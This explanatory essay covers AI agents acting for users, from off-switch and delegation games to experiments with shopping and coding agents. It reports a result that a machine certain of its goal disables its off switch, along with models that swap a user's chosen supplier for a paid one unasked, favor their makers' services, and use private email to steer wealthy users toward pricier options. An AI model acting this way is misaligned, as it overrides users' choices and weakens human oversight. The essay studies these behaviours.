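In one example from the paper, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The human makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each item is worth 1. But a machine that sees two staples will infer a strong preference and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to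 gain 4.1 later. A machine that assumed people always act on their immediate preferences would misread this human.

### The off-switch game

The simplest case of asking has a single decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine does not know the action's value to the human, and switching off has a value of zero. For a hotel assistant, switching off means not booking.

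Suppose a booking is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | If the hotel is good (0.6) | If the hotel is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Do not book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an informed user | +40 | 0 | 24 |

Asking is worth 24 because an informed user stops the booking exactly when stopping it is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does worse by waiting for a rational human to decide, and that it does strictly better if it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

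This result depends largely on the machine's uncertainty about what the human wants. A machine that is certain gains nothing by asking, and it has a reason to bypass a human who might answer wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when a human of limited rationality first communicates a preference, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a machine that always has to ask is too inefficient to be useful.

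Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error as a person choosing wrongly more often when less is at stake. With *β* = 20 in their formula, where *β* now measures how erratic the person is, the user would reject the good hotel about 12 percent of the time and accept the bad one about 5 percent. Asking would still be worth about 20. Mistakes of this kind do little harm because they are rare when more is at stake.

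### When the user has read the same reviews

Planted reviews cause a different kind of mistake, because someone has chosen which mistakes the user will make. The arithmetic below uses payoffs from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who do not work out this case themselves.

Suppose the user relies on the same distorted evidence as the assistant and therefore approves a bad booking with probability *q*. A good booking still adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 to the expected value of asking. A bad booking now happens with probability 0.4*q* and reduces value by 60, so the expected value of asking is 24 − 24*q*. This is 12 when *q* is one half and falls to 0, the same as booking at once, when *q* is 1. The user's approval also becomes weaker evidence that the hotel is good as *q* rises. After approval, the probability that the hotel is good is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*q*), which falls from 1 when *q* is 0 to the assistant's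 initial estimate of 0.6 when *q* is 1.

Asking can even leave the user worse off than if the assistant had booked at random or not booked at all. Suppose someone has also smeared the good hotel, and the user rejects it with probability *r*. Asking then yields 24(1 − *q* − *r*), which is negative when *q* + *r* > 1.

The same reviews can also stop the assistant from asking at all. Suppose they raise its estimate of the probability that the hotel is good from 0.6 to 0.9. It now expects 30 from booking at once and 36 from asking an informed user, so a question seems to be worth only 6. If the burden of interrupting the user is greater than 6, the assistant books without asking, even though the booking's true expected value is zero.

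The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to decide. A user who approves every bad hotel the assistant proposes has formal authority over the booking, but whoever wrote the reviews it relied on has much of the real authority.

### When neither side knows everything

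Even with honest evidence, the user may know less than the assistant about some things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human is fully informed. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

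| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth zero. If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So an assistant with exactly the same goal as a perfectly rational user should still sometimes act without permission.

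Garber and colleagues prove that if either player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make the decision alone. When neither does, giving the user more information never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but it can make the best assistant ask less often. The number of questions an assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered treating a machine's willingness to seek human input as a sign that it is well aligned, but noted that a strategic machine could ask only when the answer hardly mattered.

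The file example also bears on whether missing information can cause failures when agents share the same goals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) study systems in which one language model delegates tasks to others. They hold that differences in information are not a problem in isolation, since agents whose incentives are fully aligned will report truthfully. LaCroix holds that such differences can cause failures even when the goals are the same. If the user and the assistant in the file example could tell each other everything, they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. They lose a quarter of a point because they can exchange only a proposal and a yes or no. The claim by Rauba and colleagues therefore holds when communication is free and complete, but LaCroix is right when it is limited. The models that Rauba and colleagues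 study often can't share everything, because each has its own limited context window, the text it can take into account at once.

Truthful reporting doesn't prevent capture, though, because a loyal assistant can truthfully pass on a false review. Garber and colleagues allow for incomplete or noisy observations, but they assume that both players know how the observations arise, which isn't true when someone plants reviews. They also assume that asking the human has no penalty, and they cite Freedman and Gleave (2022) as showing that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on the same assumption.

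### More than one principal

All of these games have a single human, and the shared reward depends on there being only one. The paper that introduced assistance games suggests an extension in which the machine serves several people with competing objectives, but does not develop it. That would be harder because an assistant with one principal could take a stated preference as an attempt to teach it, while one of several principals may be trying to sway the outcome. Suppose two colleagues who will share a hotel ask an assistant to book at the average of the prices they name. One wants to pay $100 and the other $160. If both are honest, they get a $130 hotel. The second can get a $160 hotel by asking for $220, which gives the first a reason to name a lower price in turn.

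LaCroix treats the choice of principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside the objective and the information. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet serve one group at another's expense. For a booking assistant, those groups include the user, the operator and the provider, and developers rank them in their own rules. None of the games above can be used to judge whether a given ranking is fair, because each assumes from the start whose reward counts.

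Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating to AI can make sense for each person and still leave everyone worse off, because shared standards of knowledge decline when people stop checking. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, and looks for a solution in communication and institutional norms. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, *q* may not stay fixed. If fewer guests check what they read, planted reviews may stay up longer and mislead more people.

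### Delegating and asking for advice

Economists have also studied whether a principal should hand over a decision or only ask for advice. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an expert who knows more than the decision-maker but wants something slightly different. The expert can say anything without penalty, so economists call this "cheap talk". Wouter Dessein compared such advice with delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

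Suppose the right price for a user's hotel room is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200. The assistant can identify the right price but is biased toward spending $10 more, perhaps because of a commission. The user knows about this bias but not the right price, and wants to keep the average squared error small.

The assistant cannot credibly recommend an exact price. If the user subtracted $10 from whatever it recommended, the assistant would have a reason to add $20 to the right price. It can credibly say only whether the right price is above or below $130. The user then books at $165 or $115, the middle of each range. When the right price is $130, the assistant would like to spend $140, which is halfway between the two bookings, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers the cheaper booking when the right price is below $130 and the more expensive one when it is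 above, so it tells the truth. The table gives the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error.

| Who decides | Assistant leans $10 too high | Assistant leans $30 too high |
|---|---|---|
| User alone, booking at $150 | $28.90 | $28.90 |
| User, after the assistant's advice | $17.60 | $28.90 |
| Assistant | $10.00 | $30.00 |

With a lean of $10, the user does best to delegate, even knowing that the assistant is biased, because advice would lose so much detail that the user would do worse than by accepting the bias. With a lean of $30, advice is worthless and the user should decide alone. In this example, advice carries information only if the lean is below $25, and delegation beats deciding alone up to about $28.90. Delegation is therefore better than advice whenever advice would be of any use, which is Dessein's result for this case. The result requires the user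 to give up the decision, because a choice that the user could overrule after seeing it would be another piece of advice.

In the off-switch game, asking is better because the user has information that the assistant lacks. In the cheap-talk example, the assistant has all the information and the user can only correct for bias. In a real booking, the user knows more about their own tolerance for noise and the assistant has more information about the hotels, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask about noise and for the user to delegate the search. Aghion and Tirole add a reason for the user to interfere less: an agent has less incentive to gather information if it expects an informed principal to step in. That reason may apply more to the provider, which decides how much searching to pay for, than to the software.

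Suppose the assistant is loyal, but false information makes every right price look $10 higher than it is. If the assistant decides alone, the user overpays by $10, as with the disloyal assistant. If the user learns about the false information, they can subtract $10 from the loyal assistant's recommendation and get the right price, because the assistant has no reason to add the money back. A disloyal assistant would adjust its advice, and the user would again hear only "above $130" or "below $130". Real distortions are seldom regular enough to subtract this way. If neither the user nor the loyal assistant knows about the false information, the user overpays by $10 whether they delegate or ask for advice.

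## Shopping agents in randomised experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI assistants shop in ACES, a mock online shop, and shuffled the same products many times. Shuffling let them separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of its merits, which was not possible with sales from the airlines' screens.

### A shop with eight products

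The shop displays eight products in two rows of four, each with a price, an average rating and a number of reviews. The assistant receives a screenshot and a request to choose, for example, a good stapler for a typical person with no particular requirements. It picks one and explains why. No one earns a commission on any of the products, so any odd choice must come from how the assistant reads the page.

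The products are real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each category has 500 versions of the page, with the positions shuffled and the prices, ratings and review counts randomly changed. Each version also has a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge (the shop's endorsement) on another, and a low-stock warning on another. Because chance decides which products get the top row or the badge, a product's hidden merits can't explain why it sells better with either.

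The main tests, from August and September 2025, covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them used the extended reasoning that some models can do before they answer.

Allouah and colleagues summarised the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice among several options. It gives each product a score:

> score = position effect + badge effects + *β*₁ ln(price) + *β*₂ (rating) + *β*₃ ln(number of reviews) + a constant for that product

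The constant covers whatever makes the product attractive on every page, such as its brand. The probability of choosing a product is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all eight scores.

A feature with coefficient *β* therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a product by exp(*β*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060, and exp(1.060) is about 2.89. A product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The badge raises these odds to 0.321, a probability of 0.321/1.321, or 24.3 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other changes.

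| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets the "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

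All three models reacted to price, ratings and reviews in the direction a sensible shopper would. But for Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row raised its chance of being chosen far more than cutting its price by 10 percent.

### Position on the page

The models all tended to choose products in the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. If all eight products were identical, a shopper who ignored position would choose each one 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37 percent of the time and Claude only about 11 percent, because Claude favours the two middle columns. Gemini tends to choose from the two columns on the right.

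A preference for the top of the page can be reasonable, because shops often list better products first and the models had no information showing that this order was random. But that would not explain why each model favours a different column. When Allouah and colleagues told the assistants not to be influenced by position, the position effects for Claude and GPT-4.1 did not change by a statistically significant amount. Gemini's preference for the top row weakened but remained.

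The models might also have misread the screenshot, so the researchers replaced it with a text list of the same product data. Position still affected the models' choices. Claude would choose an identical product about 4 percent of the time in last place and about seven times as often in first place, while Gemini would choose it most often in third place. The "Overall Pick" badge had an even larger effect than before, raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 56 and 73 percent, depending on the model. Sending product data straight to assistants, as some new industry protocols do, will probably not remove these effects.

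However, these biases can change without warning. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about 7 percent in the preview but raised them by about 80 percent in the release. The most popular office lamp changed, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points, although the products were the same. Gemini's preference for the top row also grew between August and September, while the other two models showed no measurable drift. An audit of an assistant's biases may therefore be out of date within weeks.

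### Advertisements and endorsements

A "Sponsored" tag made every model slightly less likely to choose a product. But sellers buy advertisements largely to get a better position, which can outweigh the tag's effect. If a product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen moves from the bottom row to the top and gets the tag, its chance rises to about 25 percent with Claude and 20 percent with GPT-4.1. With Gemini it rises to only about 11 percent, so the advertisement might not be worth buying.

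The models relied much more on the shop's own endorsement. Here the badge was assigned at random, so it carried no information, though the models had no way to detect that either. In a real shop the badge might be a useful guide to quality, but the shop decides which product gets it. That gives the shop the kind of influence over a loyal assistant that American Airlines had over travel agents through Sabre.

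### What the user leaves unsaid

The assistants followed explicit instructions almost perfectly. When a request specified a budget, a colour or a brand that only one product matched, the three main models made no mistakes, except that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong colour 3.8 percent of the time.

The agents did worse when nobody told them what to look for. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1 percent less. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one 9.3 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 0.5 percent. In another, one listing had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1 percent, while Gemini always found it. Older models did worse on some tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, missed even a 10 percent discount about a third of the time.

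In some explanations, the agents treated all the products as the same. In others, they mentioned the lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or preferred the "standard" one. Missing a 1 percent discount hardly hurts the buyer, but it weakens a seller's reason to offer one.

Stating a preference greatly reduced the effect of a product's position. Allouah and colleagues repeated the instruction to ignore position and added that the user was price sensitive. In the September tests, the coefficients imply that under the original request a seller could charge about 105 percent more in the top row than in the bottom row with Claude, and 97 percent more with GPT-4.1, and still have the same chance of a sale. Under the new request, the figures fall to about 11 and 7 percent. The "Overall Pick" badge also lost almost all its effect on both models.

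But the same sentence also more than halved the weight that Claude gave to ratings, and nearly halved the weight that GPT-4.1 gave them. A user who cares only a little about price could therefore end up with a cheap product that other buyers disliked, much like the user in the earlier example who asked for the best hotel and lost the good flight.

### Descriptions rewritten for the assistant

Sellers can also change what the assistant reads. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category at random and had GPT-4.1 act as the seller's agent. They gave it the page and each product's sales, and it rewrote that product's title to appeal to the buying assistant. They told it not to invent features.

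The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and buyer, but a few products gained more than 20 points. One was a desk mat whose new title added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front. It gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, about 5 with Claude, and 2 with Gemini, which could have been chance.

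This may be a mild form of informational capture, since the seller shaped the evidence without saying anything false. It is hard to say whether this harmed anyone, because a clearer title could help an assistant find the right mat, and ACES does not measure which mat the user would have preferred.

### More offers and worse choices

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) can measure the buyer's loss in *Magentic Marketplace* because they set what each simulated buyer wants and how much it is worth. In their market, built at Microsoft, customers' AI assistants exchange messages with AI agents for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and amenities. A purchase that includes them all is worth twice the average price of the items, and a purchase missing even one is worth nothing. For example, if a meal costs $20 on average, getting it with all the required amenities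 is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it is therefore $22 better off, but would be $18 worse off if the restaurant lacked required parking.

When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. They did less well when they had to write their own searches and sort through the results, but the main commercial models still beat a shopper who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities.

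As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but Bansal and colleagues found that contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

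Part of the reason may be that the first offer tends to win. Bansal and colleagues report a severe "first-proposal bias" in every model, which made a faster response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better one. They suggest that longer lists lead assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, so the early offers are more likely to be bad. Suppose an assistant always accepted the first offer it received, and only three restaurants suited the customer. It would always choose a suitable restaurant if it wrote only to those three, but only 10 percent of the time if it wrote to thirty, including those three, and all were equally likely to reply first.

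In the hotel example, the remedy for leaving out the best hotel was a longer list. These results suggest that a longer list helps only if the assistant can compare the options. Businesses would also have a reason to compete on reply speed, which does little for a customer who wants parking.

### Finding out what the buyer wants

Neither experiment tested whether an assistant would ask the user questions, since the ACES request included an instruction to guess and the simulated customers stated their needs at the start. Visa announced a test of this behaviour in November 2026. In one of its 15 shopping tasks, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to find out the budget and technical requirements by talking to the customer, and it should buy nothing if no product fits.

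The test covered 22 models from 12 companies, with three attempts at each task, and 42.8 percent of the runs failed. Pass rates for individual models ranged from 28.9 to 82.2 percent. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of their runs, compared with 44.4 percent for the five that uncovered the fewest. That fits the earlier argument that asking is useful when the user knows something the assistant doesn't. Models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2 percent of the time.

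The failure rate is not a rate of bad purchases. To pass, a model had to discover every requirement as well as make the right decision, so a lucky choice counted as a failure. Visa says that 54 percent of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, which is about 23 percent of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer. NDTV Profit reported that they did not match what customers had asked for, which goes further than Visa's own account. (The company sells payment services for AI shopping, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge the reliability of these agents.)

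### When a weaker model bargains for you

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. AI agents then spent a week negotiating on their behalf without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

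The company secretly ran three other versions. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Those differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Anthropic warns that the averages may overstate the effect of bargaining if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

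Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

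So there is no good evidence that people noticed. But 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference, and the bundles they ranked differed in goods as well as prices. The fairness ratings are easier to interpret. Someone who pays $14 for an item worth having at that price has no reason to complain, because they can't see that another agent would have paid $12. Even if they suspected it, instructions might not have helped. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more or pay significantly less.

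The agents also had little information about their owners, since the interviews lasted less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Limits of the mock shops

ACES leaves out much of what a shopping assistant does. Everything the assistant needs is on one page, so it never opens a product's own page, scrolls or tries another shop. Reading further might make position matter less, but it could also leave the assistant with too many poor options, as happened in the Microsoft market. The researchers excluded reasoning models because they were slow and therefore less suitable for shopping. Newer or slower models may behave differently.

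The generic request probably makes the position effects larger than they would be for a user who explained what they wanted. A real assistant might also know the user's past purchases. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, who also tend to buy from the top of the page, so the results don't show whether someone would do better shopping without an assistant.

Nobody received the staplers or ate the meals, so the experiments can't show how often a buyer would have been disappointed. Anthropic's participants took their purchases home, but they were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market that the company had not made especially competitive. Evidence from ordinary shoppers is still scarce. The consultancy Bain, cited by NDTV Profit, estimates that AI agents account for only 0.4 percent of transactions worldwide.

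## Defaults the user never chose: software suppliers and prices matched to wealth

The models favoured different columns in the ACES shop, although nobody had paid for placement. Coding assistants also make choices that the user left open. If a programmer asks for "user authentication" without saying which company's product should check the passwords, the assistant picks one, installs it and writes code that depends on it.

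Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded these choices for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave three Claude models, working on four new projects, 100 open-ended requests that named no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use".

The assistant strongly favoured certain products. Among the answers with an identifiable main choice, it picked GitHub Actions 94 percent of the time for automated testing and release, and Stripe 91 percent of the time for payments. It always chose Vercel to host JavaScript projects, and it never made Amazon or another traditional cloud company its first choice for hosting. Claude Code passed over some products even though it could name them. For example, it mentioned Redux, a library for managing data in web applications, 23 times but never made it the first choice. In 12 percent of the answers, it recommended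 no product and wrote its own code.

These may be good choices. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether Claude picks a product because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. They also used Claude to classify its own answers. They present the results to software vendors as "competitive intelligence", which gives them some reason to stress Claude's influence.

An assistant that is unsure what the programmer wants could ask. Claude Code asked a clarifying question instead of choosing in 136 of 2,430 responses (about 6 percent). For instance, before setting up a system for background jobs, it asked how many jobs the programmer expected.

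The defaults seem to come at least partly from the model. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a further study, cites Ong and Vikati's observation that the libraries Claude Code recommends change when a release includes a new model, but not when it changes only the surrounding software. Switching to another company's assistant changes the defaults too. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave the same requests to Claude Code and to OpenAI's Codex. The two assistants had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in six of those it was to write custom code, so they agreed on an outside product in only one category.

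### Replacing a supplier the user already had

*The Invisible Hand* gives an example from one of its researchers, who was building a voice control for smart home devices with Dragonfly, a free speech framework. Some lines were missing from the code, and the researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find the bug. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which the paper calls a paid service. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

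Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, then tested how common this was. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 uses of outside services, from translation to payments, and collected 591,083 usable answers from seven models. Some prompts asked for new code. Others supplied code that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove redundant lines.

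For new code, they measured concentration with the Gini index. If *n* suppliers appear *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ times, ordered from least to most, the index is

> Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

It is 0 when every supplier appears equally often and approaches 1 when one of many suppliers appears every time. The median was 0.80. With ten suppliers, that could mean one appeared in 90 percent of the code and the other nine shared the rest equally. The most extreme case was speech recognition, where DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service 98.6 percent of the time.

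A high index doesn't prove that the choices were bad, since customers may also concentrate on the best product. But the models did not simply copy the market. Microsoft's Azure had 23 percent of the cloud market and appeared in only 2 percent of the models' cloud-hosting code, while Amazon had 32 percent of the market and appeared in over 30 percent of the code. (The prompts asked for "open-source services", an odd way to request commercial hosting, and this may have affected the answers.)

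The models replaced an existing supplier much less often. Zhang and colleagues counted 11,582 replacements, an average rate of 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9 percent, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the lowest, 1.4 percent. Most replacements happened when the model was debugging or translating, tasks that often led it to restructure the whole program. When it was adding tests or features, the rate was 0.3 percent.

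Google was the most common replacement but accounted for only about 15 percent of the total. The models also sometimes replaced a paid charting service with a free library, which may have saved the user money. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that models regularly move users to large companies' paid products. Still, a programmer who asks for a bug fix hasn't asked for a new supplier. At a rate of 2 percent, someone who makes 50 such requests should expect about one replacement.

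In a test on a smaller set of prompts, about half of them chosen because they had triggered replacements before, asking for a fair and objective answer raised the replacement rate for every model. Telling the model to keep the named service lowered the rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and for GPT-4o it fell from 26.9 to 7.5 percent. This instruction works by stating a preference that the original prompt left out, but a programmer has to know that it needs to be stated.

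### When the model's maker also sells the service

All seven of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and a preference for Google shared by all of them says little about favouritism. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether newer models prefer services linked to the company that makes them. They set 20 programming tasks that several suppliers could handle, such as storing files or converting speech to text. They then compared ten models linked to one of those suppliers with three that had no such link, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Their measure for each model is

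> share of its code that uses its own maker's services − share of the unlinked models' code that uses those services

If Google's service were simply the most popular, the unlinked models would choose it often too, and the difference would be small.

When the models wrote a single piece of code, six of the ten chose services from companies they were linked to significantly more often than the unlinked models did. The gap was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, all seven linked models in that test chose those services more often than the unlinked models did, and the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google's services slightly less often than the unlinked models did in single pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often in the project.

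Showing the agents a list of alternative suppliers reduced the excess for Amazon's Nova Pro from 51.0 to 10.6 points, but the excess for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13.1 to 19.6. A longer list may not help much if the assistant's estimates already favour one supplier.

Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent. A model's training data might have included more of its maker's documentation without anyone planning it. The comparison also can't fully correct for differences in popularity or quality, and the link between a model's maker and a service is sometimes indirect, as when the researchers group Microsoft's services with OpenAI's.

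Researchers can't remove Google's ownership of Gemini to test its effect, as they could remove the commission in the hotel example. Comparing Gemini with unlinked models is an imperfect substitute. A 39-point excess could come from an innocent default or from one the company encouraged because it profits, but either way the programmer gets a supplier they didn't choose.

### Why a software default lasts

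Users often don't object to a change of supplier. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 people with computing experience cases in which a model had replaced one service with another. Each person judged two cases, and 87 percent of the votes called the answer acceptable. The researchers infer that people hadn't noticed the change, though some may have noticed and not minded. When the researchers then pointed out the replacement in the Dragonfly case, 66 percent of participants called it unnecessary and 60 percent said it undermined their right to choose.

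An early choice of supplier can also carry over to unrelated tasks. In the ten-file projects that Catal and colleagues set, four later files had tasks that did not depend on the first file's supplier. For example, one project began with a messaging service and later needed translation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's share of the later files was 90.3 percent. Part of that reflects the model's general preference for Google, which it used in the first file about three quarters of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is a better test because it rarely started with Alibaba's services. It did so in 4.5 percent of its runs, or only about nine, and in those runs Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8 percent. A programmer might be happy to have one supplier and one bill, but by accepting the first choice would also have chosen the supplier for later tasks.

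Replacing a supplier gets harder as more code depends on it. Suppose the assistant picks a service that costs $30 a month more than an equally good one, so that switching at any point would save $720 over the next two years of the project. On the first day, switching takes one hour of a programmer's time, worth $60. A year later it takes 20 hours, worth $1,200. A programmer who notices only then will sensibly keep a service they would never have picked. Keeping it is therefore poor evidence that they wanted it, and an assistant that infers their preferences from the existing code will choose the more expensive service again.

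### The same request from a rich user and a poor one

An assistant that knows a lot about its user still needs defaults, because it has to decide how much each fact should count and the user rarely tells it. For example, an assistant that can see a user's tax return while searching for a flight needs a rule, learned or designed, for how the return should affect the search, if at all.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with such facts. It used 32 synthetic users, all called Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two possible values, and the users covered every combination. Each of the 16 wealthy users therefore had a counterpart in financial trouble who matched in the other four respects.

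Thirteen models then recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. Each category had the same 200 options at the same prices for everybody. The flights ranged from $91 to $883. The agent searched the list, could look up the user's details if it chose to, and returned five recommendations. Priyanshu and colleagues recorded the average price of the five and defined the gap as

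> gap = average price recommended to the 16 wealthy users − average price recommended to the 16 poor users

With the full profile available, Claude Opus 4.8 had a price gap of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category where their results were usable. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B, had gaps of only $13 and $14 on flights.

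These figures combine four kinds of request: a neutral one ("Find me a flight"), one for the cheapest option, one for the most comfortable, and one with a price limit. Opus 4.8 showed little or no gap when the user asked for the cheapest option or set a price limit, so its gap on neutral and comfort requests was probably well above $198.

Most of the difference came from more expensive recommendations for wealthy users. Giving the agent a user's profile raised the average recommended flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, compared with agents that knew nothing about the user. For insurance, the average rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poor users. On neutral requests, the agent gave poor users nearly the same recommendations as users it knew nothing about.

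The agents could also work out a user's wealth from email. In one version of the test, they had no profile but could open ten messages. An email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. When the agents saw only the subject lines, which were the same for both users, no model had a significant gap. When Opus 4.8 could open just two emails, its gap on flights was $248, larger than with the full profile. The gap fell to $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar pattern, and when limited to two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97 percent of trials. Reading the other emails may have weakened the effect of the financial ones.

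An agent that finds the information does not necessarily use it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 percent of trials but had a gap of only $13.

### What a wealthy user means by "cheapest"

Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation", which they define as an agent recommending more expensive options to wealthy users who haven't asked it to consider what they can afford. They compare it to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge each customer a different price. In adversarial delegation, the prices stay the same, but the customer's own agent changes its recommendations.

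"Adversarial" seems too strong for some of what the definition covers. No seller paid the agents, and a wealthy traveller may want the nonstop flight. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the gap by itself doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. They also object on privacy grounds that someone who mentions retirement savings in an email has not offered that fact for use in choosing flights. That objection would hold even if the agent chose well, although a user who connects an inbox to an assistant presumably expects it to use some of what it finds.

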